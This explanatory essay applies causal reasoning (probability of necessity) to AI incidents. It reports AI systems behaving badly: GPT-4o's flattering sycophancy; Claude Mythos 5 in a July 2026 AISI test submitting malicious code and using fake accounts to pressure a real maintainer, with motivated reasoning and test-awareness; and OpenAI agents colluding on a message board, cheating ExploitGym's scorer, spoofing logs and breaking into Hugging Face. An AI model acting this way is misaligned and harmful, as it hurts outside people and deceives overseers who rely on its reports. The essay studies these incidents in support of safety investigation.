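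The sycophancy came with the update, and users got more balanced answers after OpenAI removed the update. This is good evidence that something in the update changed the model's general behaviour, but weaker evidence about the cause of any one reply. Staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and someone who received a flattering answer on 26 April might have received one from the old version too. OpenAI published no figures for how often the model gave sycophantic replies before, during or after the update. Without the rates for the old and updated versions, nobody can put bounds on the probability of necessity (PN).

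The new system prompt doesn't help locate the cause. Even if it reduced the flattery, the old prompt may not have been at fault, because instructions can offset a tendency that came from training.

OpenAI's account of which part of the GPT-4o update had caused the model's sycophancy changed within days. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes its 29 April explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May, OpenAI named several possible causes, including changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, a score used in training that had been limiting sycophancy.

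Most of the evidence for this explanation is general. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree too much. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. These observations make both suspected causes plausible, but they don't show what effect each had in this update.

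The fact that each change looked beneficial by itself is also weak evidence that no single change caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's tests for approving releases did not include one for sycophancy, and the complete update generally did well on them despite being sycophantic. A single change that caused all the sycophancy could have passed them too.

To separate the effects of the three changes it named, OpenAI could retrain the model with one change left out at a time and measure the sycophancy of each version. That would take three more models, or six to cover every combination, since the versions with all the changes and with none already existed. OpenAI reported no such experiment. There is strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the sycophancy, but which changes were responsible remains a hypothesis, and OpenAI worded it roughly that way.

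### Three faults at once

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. The company's engineers found three faults in the systems that run the models and described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
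| A misconfiguration put stray characters in answers, such as Thai in an English reply | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

For Sonnet 4, Anthropic rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September and fixed the routing two days later. A drop in complaints that week might have come from either change, so the engineers needed separate evidence about each fault.

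For the routing fault, they could count the requests affected. The share of requests affected depended heavily on the date and on which company's platform the customer was using. A customer who got a bad answer from Sonnet 4 but doesn't know which server it came from can use these shares to put an upper limit on the probability that the fault caused it. Suppose that 2% of answers are bad even without the fault and, to make the limit as high as possible, that every misrouted request got a bad answer.

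| Where and when | Requests misrouted | Highest possible PN for a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Initially, from 5 August | 0.8% | 0.29 |
| Worst hour, on 31 August | 16% | 0.90 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 0.08 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | 0.0002 |

The 2% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The same complaint could be almost certainly unrelated to the routing fault on one platform and very probably due to it on another. Anthropic also found that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. This is a share of users, so it doesn't give the chance that misrouting caused a particular bad answer.

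Details of the incident narrow the possible causes further. Follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server as the first, so several bad answers in a row are stronger evidence of misrouting than one. Stray Thai characters suggest the misconfiguration, because few other faults would produce them. But the misconfiguration never affected other companies' platforms, such as Bedrock, so Thai characters there would need another explanation.

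The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. Engineers reduced it to a short program that gave the right results on ordinary processors and the wrong ones on Google's TPU chips. This showed that the bug could cause bad answers, but whether it appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, the evidence was that users' complaints were consistent with the bug. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled the change back there as a precaution.

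Anthropic's earlier notices were firmer than its postmortem about which models this fault had affected. Willison (2025) quotes one that listed Sonnet 4, and on 12 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) stated without qualification that Opus 3 had been affected too. The postmortem, published five days later, described both cases only as possible. This counts in its favour, since a company under pressure to explain itself could easily have kept the simpler account.

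Even for Haiku 3.5, "the cause" depends on how far back one traces the failure. The compiler bug had been present for months, but a workaround from December 2024 happened to hide it. In August the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Haiku's bad answers would not have occurred without both the bug and the removal, so both pass the but-for test.

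The engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were unhappy with, because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict their access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported. The company's tests hadn't detected the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine load balancing change that day, which had sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

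Anthropic also denied a rival explanation, that it lowers model quality when demand is high. Outsiders cannot check this denial from the postmortem, although the three faults make that explanation less necessary.

### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project instead. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

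According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. If those 43 are among the 122, the other models did so in 1 of 79 runs. The relative risk is then 16.5, so PN for using Mythos 5 rather than another model is at least 0.94. But because the other models failed only once, sampling error could lower that bound to about 0.54.

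Other possible causes lay in how AISI set up the test. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off the developers' filters for dangerous behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had instructed the models to avoid the internet. The model couldn't have reached the project without the connection, so the connection was clearly a but-for cause, and no statistics are needed to show that. It is less clear whether the filters would have stopped the attack, since AISI kept them off in its later experiments too. The Record reported that AISI accepted that its own choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

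The model's part in the incident still had to be explained. Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise, so it may have attacked them because it didn't know they were outside it. In August, AISI said it didn't yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing what the model was told. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers made such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that attacking it would have real consequences.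 The model continued from the altered summary, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions.

| What the altered summary contained | Replays in which the attack continued |
|---|---|
| All 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| All 16 clarifications and an explicit order not to attack | 3 of 25 |

The attack was close to certain in these replays, unlike bad refunds, so the upper bound on PN is useful here. The attack occurred in all 25 replays with the clarifications, which puts PN for the missing facts at zero. Allowing for sampling error, the true attack rate with the clarifications could be as low as 86%, so a cautious upper limit on PN is about 0.14.

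The explicit order prevented the attack in 22 of 25 replays. Because the attack was certain without the order, the two bounds on PN are equal, and PN for the lack of such an order is 0.88. This figure applies to a model that already had all 16 clarifications, which Mythos 5 didn't have in July. The researchers didn't report testing the order without the clarifications.

The zero applies only from the point where the replays began, when the model had already committed to the attack. The same facts might have stopped it earlier. The maintainer in a replay is also simulated, so a model that notices this has a decent reason to continue. In just 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the results of its actions were simulated, so noticing the simulation probably doesn't explain the zero. GPT-6 Astra raised that possibility so often that the researchers left that model out of their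 main analysis.

### What the model said about its reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model direct questions at the same point. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. When they let it continue instead, it attacked at the same rate as before. So its stated view of the maintainer seems to have had little effect on whether it attacked, although an answer to a direct question may not reveal what guides a model during a task.

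When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was simulated, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers also have. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They conclude that Mythos 5 likely engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that let it finish the task, whatever the evidence.

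The investigators are less sure why the model reasons like this. They suspect that its training favoured whatever conclusions helped it complete tasks, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) therefore discusses alignment as one contributor to the incident, alongside the test's security.

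Anthropic had reached a similar view before either detailed study appeared. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed both AISI's incident and separate incidents of Anthropic's own to a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's own incidents differed in that, as the company explains, the test's instructions wrongly told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, so a false belief about its targets had an obvious source.

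The agreement between AISI and Anthropic is some evidence for their conclusions, but they shared findings as they worked, so neither study independently confirms the other. Only a few researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted records. The two organisations have also given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access for a separate review.

### Why did newer models attack less?

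To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 similar exercises and ran them entirely in simulation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs, and its Opus 5.5 in none.

Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment for the drop from 60% to 0.3%, though better training could explain it. The newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that holds back because it suspects a test might not hold back in ordinary use. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

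Researchers could compare only the runs in which the model's output didn't mention a possible test, much as the shop compares conversations within one model version. That would help, but signs of a test may affect a model's behavior even when its output doesn't mention them.

A rate of zero can have more than one cause. Neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever delivered malicious code, but GPT-5.5's main stated reason for stopping was practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If the obstacles disappeared, GPT-5.5's record would probably get worse first.

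### Inferring motives from records

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of security tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, then spent days working on ways to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

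The investigators and OpenAI attributed different motives to the agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI originally said the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. This difference matters because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents trying to learn how the scorer works.

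The order of events seems to support the investigators' explanation. An agent that already has a cheat for every task has little use for the solutions, but it needs to know whether the scorer will detect the cheating. The investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning. In a post reproduced in The Code, one investigator claims a pretty good overall understanding of that reasoning on some topics, such as whether the agents knew their actions were undesired.

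The agents had tried to tamper with logs, however, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An error of that size would hardly affect a conclusion about what most of the agents were trying to do, but it matters much more for explaining what one agent did, because that agent's transcript might be spoofed. The investigators also used AI systems to help read the material, and had no strong reason to think those systems would sabotage the work.

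A motive that was common among the agents wasn't necessarily shared by all of them. At least one agent refused to join. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* includes a passage in which this agent concludes that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, and that this was wrong. The 700 participants also aren't 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they were reading one another's messages, and a few persuasive messages may have influenced hundreds of them.

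The message board is an obvious candidate cause. Using it wasn't enough to make an agent attack, since about 500 agents used it without joining in. The figures can't show whether the attack would have happened without it. To find out, someone would have to run the same agents in a copy of the internet where they could do no damage, with no way to communicate, and count the break-ins.

OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could see. They had six days on its premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident. OpenAI could also redact their report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their assurance that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. That assurance doesn't cover evidence the investigators never saw.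 A reader on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

METR had called for investigations into what motives drove an incident and how training and deployment had produced them. Records of one week in July provide evidence mostly about the motives. To explain where those motives came from, investigators would need to compare agents that OpenAI had trained differently, and only OpenAI could supply those agents.
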